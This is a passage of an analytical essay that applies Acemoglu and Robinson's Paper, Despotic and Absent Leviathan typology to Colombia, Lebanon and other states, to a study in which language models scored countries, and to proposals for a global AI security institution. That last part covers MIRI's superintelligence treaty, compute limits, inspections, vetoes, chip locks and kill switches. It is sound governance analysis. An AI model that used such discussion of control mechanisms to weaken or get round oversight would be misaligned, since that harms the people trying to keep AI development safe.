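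More local offices reduced poverty in Colombia, so most of them probably did some work, even though an office in a Paper Leviathan may exist and do nothing. Counting offices is therefore a more reasonable way to measure capacity than it seems. The result also suggests that even a rather poor state does some good where it is present.

It also identifies a cause of weakness other than fear or greed. A mayor pays for a new tax office or jail, but neighbouring towns receive much of the benefit, so even a well-meaning mayor will build too little. It concludes that a national government has to take the lead. In Colombia, however, regional politicians had spent a century trying to keep the national government out.

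### Ghost workers and borrowed forms

Argentina, Acemoglu and Robinson's other main Latin American example in *The Narrow Corridor*, has had a much larger state than Colombia. Many people on its payroll do no work and turn up only around payday. Argentines call them *ñoquis*, after the gnocchi traditionally eaten on the 29th of each month. A politician who can hand out such jobs has little reason to want recruitment by merit. The number of officials can therefore be a misleading measure of state capacity, since services may be poor whether the payroll is long or short.

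Foreign governments and lenders can make this worse. In *Looking Like a State* (2013), the development scholars Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe "isomorphic mimicry", in which a government copies the outward form of institutions that work elsewhere without acquiring their function. It may pass a model procurement law or open an anti-corruption agency, and donors reward it for doing so because a new law is easier to see than an honest contract. The government gains money and respectability, and the pressure to improve anything fades. (International bodies with mandates that they cannot enforce may benefit in the same way.)

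Mimicry explains why a Paper Leviathan can look better every year on a checklist of reforms. The idea is easy to overuse, because a new institution that is failing can at first look identical to one that was never meant to succeed. In 2013 a critic could have called Colombia's restitution agency an imitation, because it had received tens of thousands of claims and returned one family to its land. By 2026 it had handed over more than 650,000 hectares.

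### Colombia in 2025 and 2026

The FARC disarmed after the 2016 peace accord, but the state did not take its place in much of the countryside. Other rebel groups and drug traffickers have been fighting over the territory. In February 2026, the United Nations warned that Colombia risked returning to the serious human rights situation it had faced before the accord (ICTJ, *Human Rights Situation in Colombia is Backsliding, UN Warns*, 2026).

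Human Rights Watch reports that more than 64,000 people fled after the National Liberation Army, a guerrilla group founded in the 1960s, set out in January 2025 to retake Colombia's Catatumbo region, near Venezuela. Between January and August, armed groups or fighting prevented more than 137,000 people across the country from leaving their communities. Before the 2026 elections, Colombia's human rights ombudsman called for urgent protective measures in 224 of the country's 1,103 municipalities. In November 2025, the broadcaster Caracol published evidence that some intelligence officials and members of the security forces had been helping a group of former FARC fighters.

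The peace accord included a programme to bring state institutions into 170 of the worst affected municipalities. The municipal study recommends this kind of national effort, but the government has made limited progress, and in 2024 the poverty rate in those places was still more than double the national rate. Payments to victims of the conflict have also been slow. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2025* (2025) said that around 16 per cent of 9.7 million registered victims had received reparations. A year later, it was 17 per cent of more than 10 million. The number still waiting had probably not fallen, because the register was growing at least as fast as the state was paying victims.

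Colombia now fits the other half of the definition less well, because its rulers face some control. In 2022 voters elected Gustavo Petro, a former guerrilla whom the traditional parties opposed, and reported abuses by the security forces have declined since then. In 2025 the Constitutional Court ordered a review of the government unit responsible for carrying out the peace accord. These checks help little in Catatumbo, where an armed group can overrule both the voters and the court.

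Taxation may now be the harder problem. Fergusson (2025) argues in *Colombia's Missing Fiscal Pact* that politics has been more open since the 1990s, which has led people to demand more public services. The state has become more responsive, but Colombians still distrust it and are reluctant to pay for it through broad taxes. Public finances have become fragile, and he expects repeated crises unless the country can agree on who should pay. The Red Queen effect should make people more willing to fund a state they partly control, but this has not happened in Colombia so far.

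## How to tell the three failures apart, and how well the typology is supported

Colombia was the original example of a Paper Leviathan, but by 2026 its voters and courts could restrain its rulers more than the definition allows. Three questions make it easier to decide what to call Colombia now, or any other country:

1. Does any body hold formal authority over everyone in the territory?
2. Can that body enforce its decisions?
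3. Can the people subject to it restrain those who hold it?

The three answers are yes, yes and no for a Despotic Leviathan, yes, no and no for a Paper Leviathan, and all yes for a Shackled Leviathan. For an Absent Leviathan the first answer is no, so the other two questions hardly apply, although people may be well able to stop anyone who tries to take charge.

The answers can differ between regions and decades, so the questions need a place and a date:

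| Place and period | Formal authority? | Enforcement? | Restraint? | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1959 | Yes | Yes | No | Despotic |
| Rwanda since 2000 | Yes | Yes | No | Despotic |
| Nigeria under Abacha | Yes | No | No | Paper |
| Colombia around 2000 | Yes | Not in much of the countryside | Little | Paper |
| The Tiv before British rule | No | No | People could bring down a leader | Absent |
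| Lebanon, 2009 to 2018 | Yes | Rarely | Depends on who counts | Paper or Absent |
| Ramón Isaza's territory around 2000 | No | Yes | No | None |

Isaza's paramilitaries governed without legal authority. The typology has no category for this, though a farmer living under them might have found their rule much like that of a small despotic state.

### Rwanda and Lebanon

In his Munich lecture on 17 November 2015, Acemoglu listed Rwanda as a Paper Leviathan, alongside the Ottoman Empire, Turkey, Pakistan and Guatemala. In a paper dated nine weeks later, 19 January 2016, he and Robinson called it a Real Leviathan. The lecture had a single category for authoritarian state-building, which Acemoglu associated with low capacity. The paper added a second category for capable states, which fitted Rwanda better. Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that the differences between the two kinds were "largely historical",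 because rulers in China and Rwanda had inherited a long tradition of central rule and most post-colonial rulers had not.

The three questions support the later label for Rwanda, as long as "enforcement" means carrying out what a government tries to do. Rwanda's government can move farmers off their land and choose their crops, so it can clearly enforce decisions, even though its low tax revenue would suggest a Paper Leviathan.

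Lebanon is harder to place because the third question has two reasonable answers. In their book, Acemoglu and Robinson treat Lebanon as an Absent Leviathan "in all but name", behind a modern façade. They say power-sharing gives each community a veto over anything the others want. Robinson told the magazine Prospect that society dominates the state in Lebanon, Yemen and large parts of Africa. On this reading, the people subject to the Lebanese state restrain it so tightly that it can hardly act.

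But communal leaders held the vetoes, and a veto can only block action. Their followers could not even get the rubbish collected. If restraint means being able to correct or remove the people in office, ordinary citizens had very little of it while parliament extended its four-year term to nine years.

Lebanon resembles the Tiv if we look at its communal leaders, and a Paper Leviathan if we look at everyone else. The Paper Leviathan reading suits a theory of liberty better, because domination happens to ordinary people, but the comparison with the Tiv better explains why the state is so inactive.

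The same ambiguity affects much of Africa. In 2016 Acemoglu and Robinson wrote that most post-colonial states were at best Paper Leviathans, which form where society is too weak to control its rulers. In their 2023 article, they give "many parts of sub-Saharan Africa" as examples of weak states, which in their model arise where society is too strong. Both explanations can be true of different countries, but not of the same country at the same time. The difference matters in practice because people who block the state out of fear need some assurance that they could control it, while people whose rulers profit from keeping it weak need to organise against those rulers.

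### Where a Paper Leviathan belongs on the diagram

Acemoglu's lecture put states stunted from the bottom and states stunted from the top on opposite sides of the corridor. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2016 paper instead suggests a sequence, with the Paper Leviathan in the middle. Strong norms can prevent any state from forming, a somewhat weaker society may get a Paper Leviathan, and a "prostrate" one may get a Real Leviathan.

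Ebrahim Songhori's *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* takes a third view, placing Paper and Absent Leviathans in the same region of the diagram and separating them by legal form. In his scheme, a Paper Leviathan has a constitution and institutions but cannot enforce its authority, while an Absent Leviathan has no constitution or institutions.

Legal form doesn't separate the three failures well today. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that all 195 countries have states and laws, so by this standard none has an Absent Leviathan. Songhori's two examples of an Absent Leviathan are Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but the Congo has the legal forms of a state. The book's first chapter retells a Congolese joke that the country has had six constitutions since 1960, all with the same Article 15, which tells citizens to fend for themselves.

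The book groups Lebanon with the Tiv because both societies feared what a stronger state would do. This fear separates the Absent Leviathan from states whose rulers prefer weakness, but applying the distinction requires finding out why a state is weak. According to the book, Colombia had both a society that feared a stronger state and rulers who preferred a weak one.

Michael Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power offers a simpler solution. Whether rulers can decide without society is one question and whether they can carry out their decisions is another, so each of the four types has its own box:

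| | Rulers can carry out decisions | Rulers cannot carry out decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Rulers can decide without society** | Despotic Leviathan | Paper Leviathan |
| **Rulers cannot decide without society** | Shackled Leviathan | Absent Leviathan |

This also explains why the Paper Leviathan has no obvious place on Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram. The vertical axis adds Mann's two powers together, so any single score for a state like Abacha's would be a compromise between them. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge the distinction in a footnote to their 2016 paper, where they mention that some scholars would say a capable state has infrastructural power and would reserve "strength" for the state's independence from society.

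Mann's scheme doesn't resolve the difficulty over Lebanon, because a president who has to consult eighteen communities may still ignore most of the people in them. It also has no scale for society's ability to organise, so it can't represent a race between society and the state. The contest model is therefore probably more useful for thinking about how countries change, though Mann's scheme is probably better for sorting them.

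### Twelve countries scored by language models

For a preprint dated July 2026, Songhori chose twelve countries so that at least two would represent each of the four types. He had four language models, from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, score each country by decade up to 2020.

Each model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened the state or society in a given decade. It then scored the decade on each axis, using that list, its scores for earlier decades and a fixed scale from 0 to 10. On the state's scale, 0 to 2 meant collapse and 9 to 10 meant that the state could enforce almost anything. Including the earlier scores kept the path smooth, but one early mistake could affect every later decade.

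Most countries ended up where Songhori expected. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout, China and Iran rose above it, and Chile left it with the 1973 coup and returned after 1990. India finished high on both axes. He counts one exception, Zambia, which he had expected to be a Paper Leviathan. The models put it in the corridor because it has had multiparty politics and peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

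The results are less encouraging for the Paper Leviathan as a separate type. These are the final scores from the model he used as his reference, Claude Opus 4.8:

| Country | Expected type | Society | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Paper | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Zambia | Paper | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Lebanon | Paper | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Somalia | Absent | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| DR Congo | Absent | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Of the three expected Paper Leviathans, Zambia is in the corridor, Colombia is at its lower edge and Lebanon is next to Somalia. The Congo, an expected Absent Leviathan, has a weak state and an equally weak society, which is closer to the definition of a Paper Leviathan. Songhori's rule of thumb is that a country is in the corridor when its two scores are close, so the Congo might even qualify. The scores separate despotic states from shackled ones quite well, but they do little to separate paper states from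 absent ones.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Songhori compared the reference model's scores with ratings from V-Dem, a large project in which experts rate countries' political institutions. He used rank correlation, which is 1 when two series rank their values in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For the power of society, the correlation was 0.89 in China and 0.87 in France. It was −0.10 in the United States, where V-Dem's rating is high throughout, so there is almost no variation to match.

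Two series that both rise over a century will correlate even if their changes in each decade don't match, so he also compared the changes from one period to the next. The median correlation between these changes across the twelve countries is about 0.33 for society and 0.14 for the state. Results vary a lot between countries, from −0.33 to 0.79 for the state, partly because the comparison covers only six periods for several of them.

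The poor match for the state may be due to the V-Dem measure that Songhori chose, which covers how much territory the government controls. Most established states score near the top and stay there, and even Iran in the 1880s ranks high. The measure therefore can't show the growth of a tax office or a school system. Songhori chose it before looking at the correlations, which was good practice, but another V-Dem measure might have been a fairer test.

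Even a closer match with V-Dem's ratings would not have shown that the scores were right, because the models had almost certainly been trained on those ratings or on writing based on them. As Songhori acknowledges, a model that had memorised the ratings could reproduce them without measuring anything. He calls the result "concurrent consistency", meaning that the scores fit existing expert opinion.

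A more direct problem is that the scoring prompt describes the task as placing a country in the space of *The Narrow Corridor*. Songhori prints one exchange in full, about Britain from 1829 to 1838. The model's list of events ended with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of Britain moving within the corridor. That note was then included in the prompt that asked for the scores, and the model returned a nearly balanced 7.5 for society and 8.0 for the state. The history may well justify those scores, but the model had been given the book's assessment of the period before it produced them.

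The four models agree only moderately. Songhori measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, even a tentative conclusion requires at least 0.67. Alpha is 0.68 for changes in the state's power. For society, it is 0.70 in his text but 0.66 in his table, so whether it meets the minimum depends on which figure is correct.

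Agreement between the models was fairly high on how Lebanon's state had changed (0.71) but much lower on its society (0.34, the lowest figure for society in the table). Lebanon's society is what makes the country hard to classify.

Translating the prompts for five of the countries into Arabic, Chinese, French, Persian and Spanish hardly changed the scores. This rules out some effects of wording, but the models often still reasoned in English and presumably drew on the same sources. Removing the book's name and vocabulary from the prompts would be a more useful check, and it would be easy to do, since the whole study cost about $15 in model fees. Songhori also suggests testing the models on invented histories, which they could not have memorised.

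### Tests that don't need a score

Other researchers have tested parts of the theory more rigorously within single countries. Heldring's work on Rwanda and the study of Colombian municipalities both used historical differences to separate cause from effect. They are good evidence about obedience and local state capacity, but neither compares one type of Leviathan with another.

The end of communism comes closer to a comparison of types. In their World Bank slides, Acemoglu and Robinson treat the collapse of the Soviet Union as one shock that sent Poland, Russia and Tajikistan in different directions, depending on the balance between state and society in each. Like their comparison of Prussia, Switzerland and Montenegro, this one is weak because the three countries differed in many other ways and nobody had measured the balance beforehand.

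The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse compared countries that were more alike. Acemoglu and Robinson summarise her 2007 work as finding that post-communist states became more capable where parties competed, as in Hungary and Poland, and less so where one party dominated, as in the Czech Republic and Slovakia. They say their theory "nests" hers, meaning that it includes her finding as a special case.

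Her finding does fit the idea that competition builds states. But party leaders are mostly members of the political elite, and Acemoglu and Robinson concluded from Gilgamesh that rivals within an elite tend to end up colluding. They would have to say that Polish and Hungarian voters kept the parties from doing so. That may be true, but the theory needs a way to tell beforehand when party competition counts as the power of society and when it is only a dispute within the elite.

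*Without liberty and justice, what extremes to expect*, a more theoretical economics discussion paper, examines how far the game theorist Ken Binmore's account of social contracts supports the idea of a corridor. It uses biologists' model of competing species to describe what happens outside the corridor, with Russia and China as contemporary examples. Like the earlier models, it can't show that real countries behave this way.

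### State and society as single actors

*A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty*, a mostly favourable review in the magazine Liberal Currents, makes the same complaint as Dixit, that "state" and "society" need to be broken down. It argues that the model is too coarse for the history in the book and should pay more attention to factions within society, which can threaten liberty as seriously as a state can.

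Lebanon's place on the diagram depends heavily on how the power of its society is scored. Society appears to dominate the state if the scorer adds up the strength of all eighteen communities, but it appears able to do hardly anything if the scorer lets them cancel one another out. The diagram has no rule for choosing between these methods, which may be one reason the four language models gave different answers.

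Acemoglu and Robinson do break the categories down when they write about particular places. In the Munich lecture, Acemoglu separated central elites from local ones. A national government may want to modernise labour relations in a region, while local elites resist because they would lose income. His example was Mexico, where the long-ruling Institutional Revolutionary Party built up the state but made limited progress in Chiapas and Oaxaca.

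This is a fair defence of their history but a weaker one of the typology. If the decisive conflict in Chiapas was between two parts of the elite, a diagram that gives the elite a single axis can't show it. The practical solution may be to ask the three questions separately about each group in a country that has power over the others.

Dixit also wants the authors to address counterexamples to their thesis. The most important is China's long boom under despotic rule, which they expect to end. Zambia is a less important one, if Songhori was right to expect a Paper Leviathan there. The models' results suggest that a Paper Leviathan can enter the corridor within a few decades, but the theory does little to explain how.

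### The role of ideas

In *The statist neo-institutionalism of Acemoglu and Robinson*, the economic historian Deirdre McCloskey praises the authors' scholarship but rejects much of their argument. She thinks they explain history mechanically and neglect ideas, above all the liberalism she believes made the modern world. She also accuses them of confusing necessary conditions with sufficient ones.

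Even if every free country has a capable state and an organised society, a country can have both without being free, as the United States did in the era of sundown towns.

Acemoglu and Robinson answer that the corridor is a process and that a society has to travel a long way along it before it achieves liberty. This is consistent with what happened in America. But it also means that a lack of liberty inside the corridor never counts against the theory, unless they say how long the journey should take.

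Acemoglu and Robinson have since moved some way towards McCloskey on ideas. In a later paper, *Nonmodernization, Power-Culture Trajectories, and the Dynamics of Political Institutions*, they argue that each path depends on a culture that makes its arrangements seem legitimate, and that nobody can understand a Despotic Leviathan like China's without taking culture into account. In their account, culture mainly helps an existing distribution of power to last. McCloskey makes the stronger claim that new ideas remade the world.

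Adding culture makes the theory harder to disprove, because it gives researchers another way to explain a country that doesn't fit. The paper also describes only three paths, to Despotic, Absent and Shackled Leviathans, and omits the Paper Leviathan, as the contest model does.

### Whether a shackled state ever stops growing

McCloskey also complains that Acemoglu and Robinson are too enthusiastic about a bigger state, as long as it is caged. Pierre Lemieux, who reviewed the book for the Cato Institute, develops this into an argument against the Red Queen effect. He says that if state and society keep growing stronger together, the state must eventually have total power over society while society has total power to resist it, which is impossible.

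That contradiction is avoidable. In the corridor, the state's power is largely its ability to carry out decisions, and society's is its ability to influence those decisions, so both can be very high at once. The contest model also has a ceiling for each side, but this is an assumption of the model.

Lemieux makes a better argument with a story from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A master lets his 100 slaves decide everything about their lives by majority vote. Each of them now controls 1 per cent of every slave's life, including his own. The group holds all the power the master once had, but each member is still almost powerless. By the standard of liberty as freedom from domination, which Acemoglu and Robinson themselves adopt, these people are not free.

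The theory needs some limit on what even a well-controlled state should do. To set one, Acemoglu and Robinson propose in the World Bank slides that the proper scope of the state depends mainly on how much of it society can control. They apply this to Sweden, where the government and its allies changed wages directly. Standard economic theory recommends leaving prices alone and redistributing through taxes, but they prefer the Swedish approach in this case because it gives the state less to administer, which makes the state easier to control.

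Lemieux doubts that altering prices is a light form of government. He points to Sweden's rent controls, under which people wait eight to ten years to rent legally in Stockholm. Acemoglu and Robinson could accept that drawback and still defend their rule, but it would be hard to apply because a government would need to know, before creating a programme, how much control society could exercise over it.

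Lemieux's most useful objection for the typology is that states often strengthen the cage of norms. Acemoglu and Robinson present the state as something that can break the cage, but some of Lemieux's evidence comes from their own book. Saudi Arabia's rulers, for example, enforced religious rules because it was in their interest. A woman in such a country can live under both a despotic state and a cage of norms. Someone applying the three questions would identify the despotism but miss the cage, because the questions are only about whoever holds formal authority.

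## What the typology means for a global AI security institution

A global AI security institution would be an international body with a mandate to prevent catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) by inspecting, restricting or stopping dangerous work. No such body exists, but the idea has reached the United Nations. One candidate to lead the UN wants AI regulated much as nuclear weapons are (AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, the secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments to agree within a year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

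Acemoglu and Robinson built their typology for states. How much of it applies to a global AI security institution depends on what the institution could do, and proposals differ widely on that.

### From shared standards to a ban

The mildest designs leave nearly all power with national governments. *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published by the National University of Singapore, proposes an agency that would gather evidence, support common safety tests and help governments regulate, but would not license every model. ICT4Peace (2026) uses bank regulation as a precedent. After the 2008 financial crisis, countries kept their own banking rules but agreed that banks whose failure could endanger the global system must meet shared standards. Either kind of body could easily be too weak to work, but it would have little power to abuse.

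A stronger group of proposals copies the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that each government regulate the companies that train the largest AI systems. An International AI Agency would monitor these national regimes and eventually inspect data centres. Countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. This could be a severe penalty because many steps in making these chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a similar system, in which serious violators could also lose access to shared computing power.

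The IAEA's 35-member board decides most questions by simple majority, so no single country has a veto. But the agency has to leave enforcement to the UN Security Council, where five countries each have a veto. Brundage points out in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* that copying the agency would not settle what to do about a country that refuses to follow the rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has published a draft treaty that does try to settle it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues think the ban might have to last for decades.

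Their treaty limits training, the process in which computers adjust a model's internal numbers until it performs well. It bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than some models near the frontier needed in 2025, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s can do 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden cluster of the permitted size would be of little use for a banned project.

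These limits would soon become inadequate, because each year better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third. The treaty therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient, and lets officials change the limits quickly.

An Executive Council, made up at first of the United States and China, would govern the coalition of member states. It would appoint a Director-General to run a technical body, and each council member could veto that body's decisions. The rules vary by type of decision:

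| Decision | Who can take it | If the two powers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Allow a training run between the two limits | American and Chinese inspectors together | The run does not start |
| Inspect a suspected secret site | Both council members together | No inspection takes place |
| Change the limits in an emergency | The Director-General | The change lapses after 30 days |
| Amend the treaty | Both council members together | The text stays as it is |
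| Use force against a project aimed at superintelligence | Any member state | The attack can go ahead, and the council reviews it afterwards |

The council could also make a violator give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and that the technology may not either. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals generally depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips. The MIRI plan would start with inspectors who have physical access to the machines, which is cruder but possible now.

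Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium, but an inspector cannot tell what chips are computing by counting them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that an "IAEA for AI" could copy the IAEA's form without the physical measurements that make its findings credible. That would be isomorphic mimicry on a global scale and would probably produce a Paper Leviathan.

### Who the "society" would be

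In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, society is everyone outside the elite that controls the state. For a global AI body, society could mean member states, AI companies or the public, and these groups' interests conflict.

The states disagree about limits on AI. The Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) describes an American fear that binding limits would hold back American firms while China advances, and Chinese reluctance to accept rules written elsewhere. Most countries in Africa and the wider Global South use AI systems that others build and may suffer more than their share of the harm, but limits can look unfair to them too. At the Barbados summit, the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

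The companies are just as divided. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). Companies also have knowledge that any regulator would need, and some politicians suspect them of wanting rules that would protect their own dominance.

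The public has the least organised voice. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to decide how fast the technology should advance. The assembly would give people a regular occasion to act together, as national elections do. But it would be easy to ignore if it controlled no money, inspectors or appointments.

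A government's veto protects its people only if they have some control over the government. This is a problem for the simplest design, which is to let governments speak for their people, as most international bodies do. Lebanon's communal vetoes did little for ordinary residents. China, one of the two veto holders in the MIRI draft, is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of a Despotic Leviathan.

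It is also unclear who the elite would be. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would run the body and be the members best able to defy it. Other countries could raise complaints, recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, but could never outvote the council. The body might look despotic to Brazil, because it could enforce its rules there and Brazilians could do little to restrain it. Either great power would see something more like the Lebanese state, which can hardly act when a strong community objects.

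### Borrowed capacity

In the contest model, the elite owns its capacity and loses it only gradually, through neglect. A global AI body, by contrast, would depend on others for most of its capacity. Its inspectors would need governments to let them in, and its records of chip sales would come from manufacturers and customs offices. Under the MIRI draft, the council members would pay the regular budget. The technical body would have no spies of its own and would rely on members' intelligence services, because Scher and colleagues found no precedent for an international body with the intelligence capability it would need. Members would also supply any military force.

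States that support a global AI security institution can withdraw that support overnight. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union about 5 per cent, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). If the United States closed its data centres to inspectors, the institution could no longer monitor most of the world's AI hardware, regardless of the treaty's terms.

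Each large lender can therefore check the body by withholding inspectors, money and data, without any provision in a charter. An ordinary taxpayer has no such check, since no state collapses because one person stops paying. This check also doesn't help both sides grow stronger, as society's control of the state does in the corridor. The more freely a great power can withhold what it lends, the less the body can do about that power's own conduct.

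The body could try to own some capacity itself. To deter withdrawal, Scher and colleagues suggest chips with locks that work only while several countries keep approving them, and switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's clusters, but they leave both out of the draft. Such devices would make the body much less dependent on continued goodwill, but they would also let whoever controlled them switch off the computers of a country that merely objected to a decision.

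### Rivalry and fear as reasons to build

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, elites build capacity mainly because they are competing with society for power. Members would probably build up an AI security body because they feared AI, whether or not anyone was competing with the body for power.

Fear can be enough to start an institution, but it may not be enough to sustain one. If the institution prevented most disasters, its members might wonder why they were funding it. The rivalry between state and society in the model doesn't fade this way, because each side keeps watching the other. Fear also doesn't determine what kind of institution people build. War pushed the Swiss towards shared government and Brandenburg towards a dominant ruler. An AI emergency could also lead countries either to pool authority or to defer to whichever power could act fastest.

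The rivalry in the MIRI draft is between the two countries on the council. Each would run its own verification effort, and the technical body would have to give both everything it learned. If each suspected the other of hiding something, both would have good reason to get better at detection. This is the closest thing in the plan to a Red Queen effect. But the two governments would own the resulting capability, and the competition would do little for the other members, who would have no control over how either government used it.

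A balance among many actors would require them to organise. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that groups fail to organise when members can't communicate, have no way to build trust and don't expect a shared future. Governments can communicate easily, and a danger that threatens everybody might lead them to expect a shared future. Trust is scarcer, but frequent inspections might build some.

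### Leaving the institution

A state can leave a treaty more easily than most people can leave their state. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and faced only limited consequences.

Scher and colleagues try to make leaving the organisation unattractive. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and either hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them unusable. Even then, members could attack it if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. The same would apply to a country that had never joined, so a small country could not escape the organisation's rules by leaving.

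A threat to leave would be much more credible from the United States or China. No one seems likely to make either of them hand over its chips, and if one left, the other would probably see no point in staying. The right to withdraw is therefore a strong check for the two members that already have vetoes, and a weak one for everyone else. It may also reduce the incentive to improve the institution, because a government that can leave has less need to spend years organising with others to reform it.

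### One failure may be enough

States can fail badly and recover, as Athens did after its tyrants. Acemoglu's model of states that are strong by consent assumes this kind of recovery is possible, since citizens can replace a ruler who cheats.

Scher and colleagues write that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", which is a very demanding standard. Suppose that 50 forbidden projects begin over several decades, and that the institution has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance that it stops them all is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 per cent. A police force that stopped 99 per cent of crimes would be outstanding, but if every AI project that got through ended in catastrophe, the same success rate would leave roughly a two in five chance of catastrophe.

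How far this applies depends on which danger the institution is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive other AI catastrophes, such as large cyberattacks or the use of new biological weapons. An institution could learn from those and from smaller failures. In Barbados, Guterres asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses so that countries could learn from one another. The "one chance" argument is therefore strong for the worst case but fairly weak for most of an AI security institution's year-to-year work.

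The world might also be unable to recover if the institution, or the countries behind it, used control of chips to become impossible to remove.

### Why counting checks is misleading

An advance check is a power to stop an institution before it acts, for example by vetoing a decision or refusing to let inspectors in. An after-the-fact check is a power to review, reverse or punish what the institution has done, or to remove its leaders, as Athens did through ostracism.

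The effect of a veto depends on what happens when nobody agrees, so counting the checks in a treaty doesn't show what each one does. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China have to agree before a medium-sized training run can start, and also before the coalition inspects a suspected site. If they disagree about a training run, a potentially dangerous activity doesn't go ahead, which makes the institution cautious. If they disagree about an inspection, the coalition can't look for such activity at the site, which leaves the institution helpless.

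The effect of vetoes also depends on who holds them and whether the holders vote alike. Suppose each country with a veto would approve a justified inspection nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Two countries would both approve it 81 per cent of the time, five would all approve it about 59 per cent of the time, and ten only 35 per cent. But if two allies always vote together, their two vetoes obstruct inspections no more than one would. A single veto can be a greater obstacle than all the others combined if the suspected country holds it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* draws this lesson from the nuclear regime and recommends rules to prevent powerful members from shielding themselves.

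After-the-fact checks allow quick action, but they can't undo some of its results, and they work only if someone is still strong enough to use them. It would therefore make sense to let the institution take easily reversible actions, such as pausing a training run, without prior consent, and to review them soon afterwards. Irreversible actions need consent beforehand unless waiting for it would be more dangerous than acting without it.

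The MIRI draft follows this principle in some places. The Director-General can change the limits at once, and the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. But an inspection, which does little lasting damage, needs prior agreement from both great powers, while a single country can bomb a data centre and face a review later. Scher and colleagues allow unilateral force because no agreement can stop a country from defending itself when it feels it must. They also require countries to treat force as a last resort and to say publicly what would end it.

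Even so, the review may be weaker than it looks. The council needs consensus for all its "proactive" decisions, but the draft doesn't define "proactive". If the term covers a ruling that an attack was unjustified, the United States and China, the two countries most able to launch such an attack, could each block a ruling against itself, and only other countries would be subject to the check.

### Kant's warning about world government

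In *Perpetual Peace*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant argued against a single world state. He accepted that separate states always live under some threat of war, but he still preferred this to a "universal monarchy" in which one power had outgrown and absorbed the others. He thought that laws lose force as a government's territory expands, so a world monarchy would first become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

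In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, Kant expected a Despotic Leviathan to lose its capacity and become an Absent one, perhaps after a period as a Paper Leviathan. His preferred alternative partly resembles theirs. He wrote that peace should come from a balance among the powers and "their most vigorous competition", not from weakening them all. But he meant a balance between states, while Acemoglu and Robinson mean one between a state and its own people.

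The American philosopher John Rawls restated Kant's warning in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He thought a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil strife as regions and peoples tried to win their freedom. Kant described one failure leading to the other, whereas Rawls presented them as alternatives.

Defenders of a world authority can reply with Hobbes's argument. Independent states can sign treaties, but each has reason to keep its word only while doing so suits it, so lasting peace may require a power above them all. That power need not be despotic, since not all national governments are. But how it is established may matter a great deal. *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), a study of Kant's argument, discusses the danger of despotism in connection with a "state of states" established by coercion. It also stresses that Kant saw a state as individuals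 who organise themselves politically and whose rights come first. On that view, the consent of governments that do not answer to their own people would not be enough to make a world authority legitimate.

An AI security institution would be much narrower than the governments that Kant and Rawls had in mind. Rawls used "world government" to mean a single regime with the legal powers that central governments normally have, and a body that inspected data centres would lack almost all of those powers. Their warning applies more strongly as the institution's mandate grows. Besides chips, the MIRI draft already covers researchers, whose employment inspectors might monitor, and military action in countries that never signed. Scher and colleagues also note that if AI systems could do much of AI research, the authorities would have to control how people use existing models as well as how companies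 train new ones. The longer governments wait, the more intrusive an effective institution would probably have to be.

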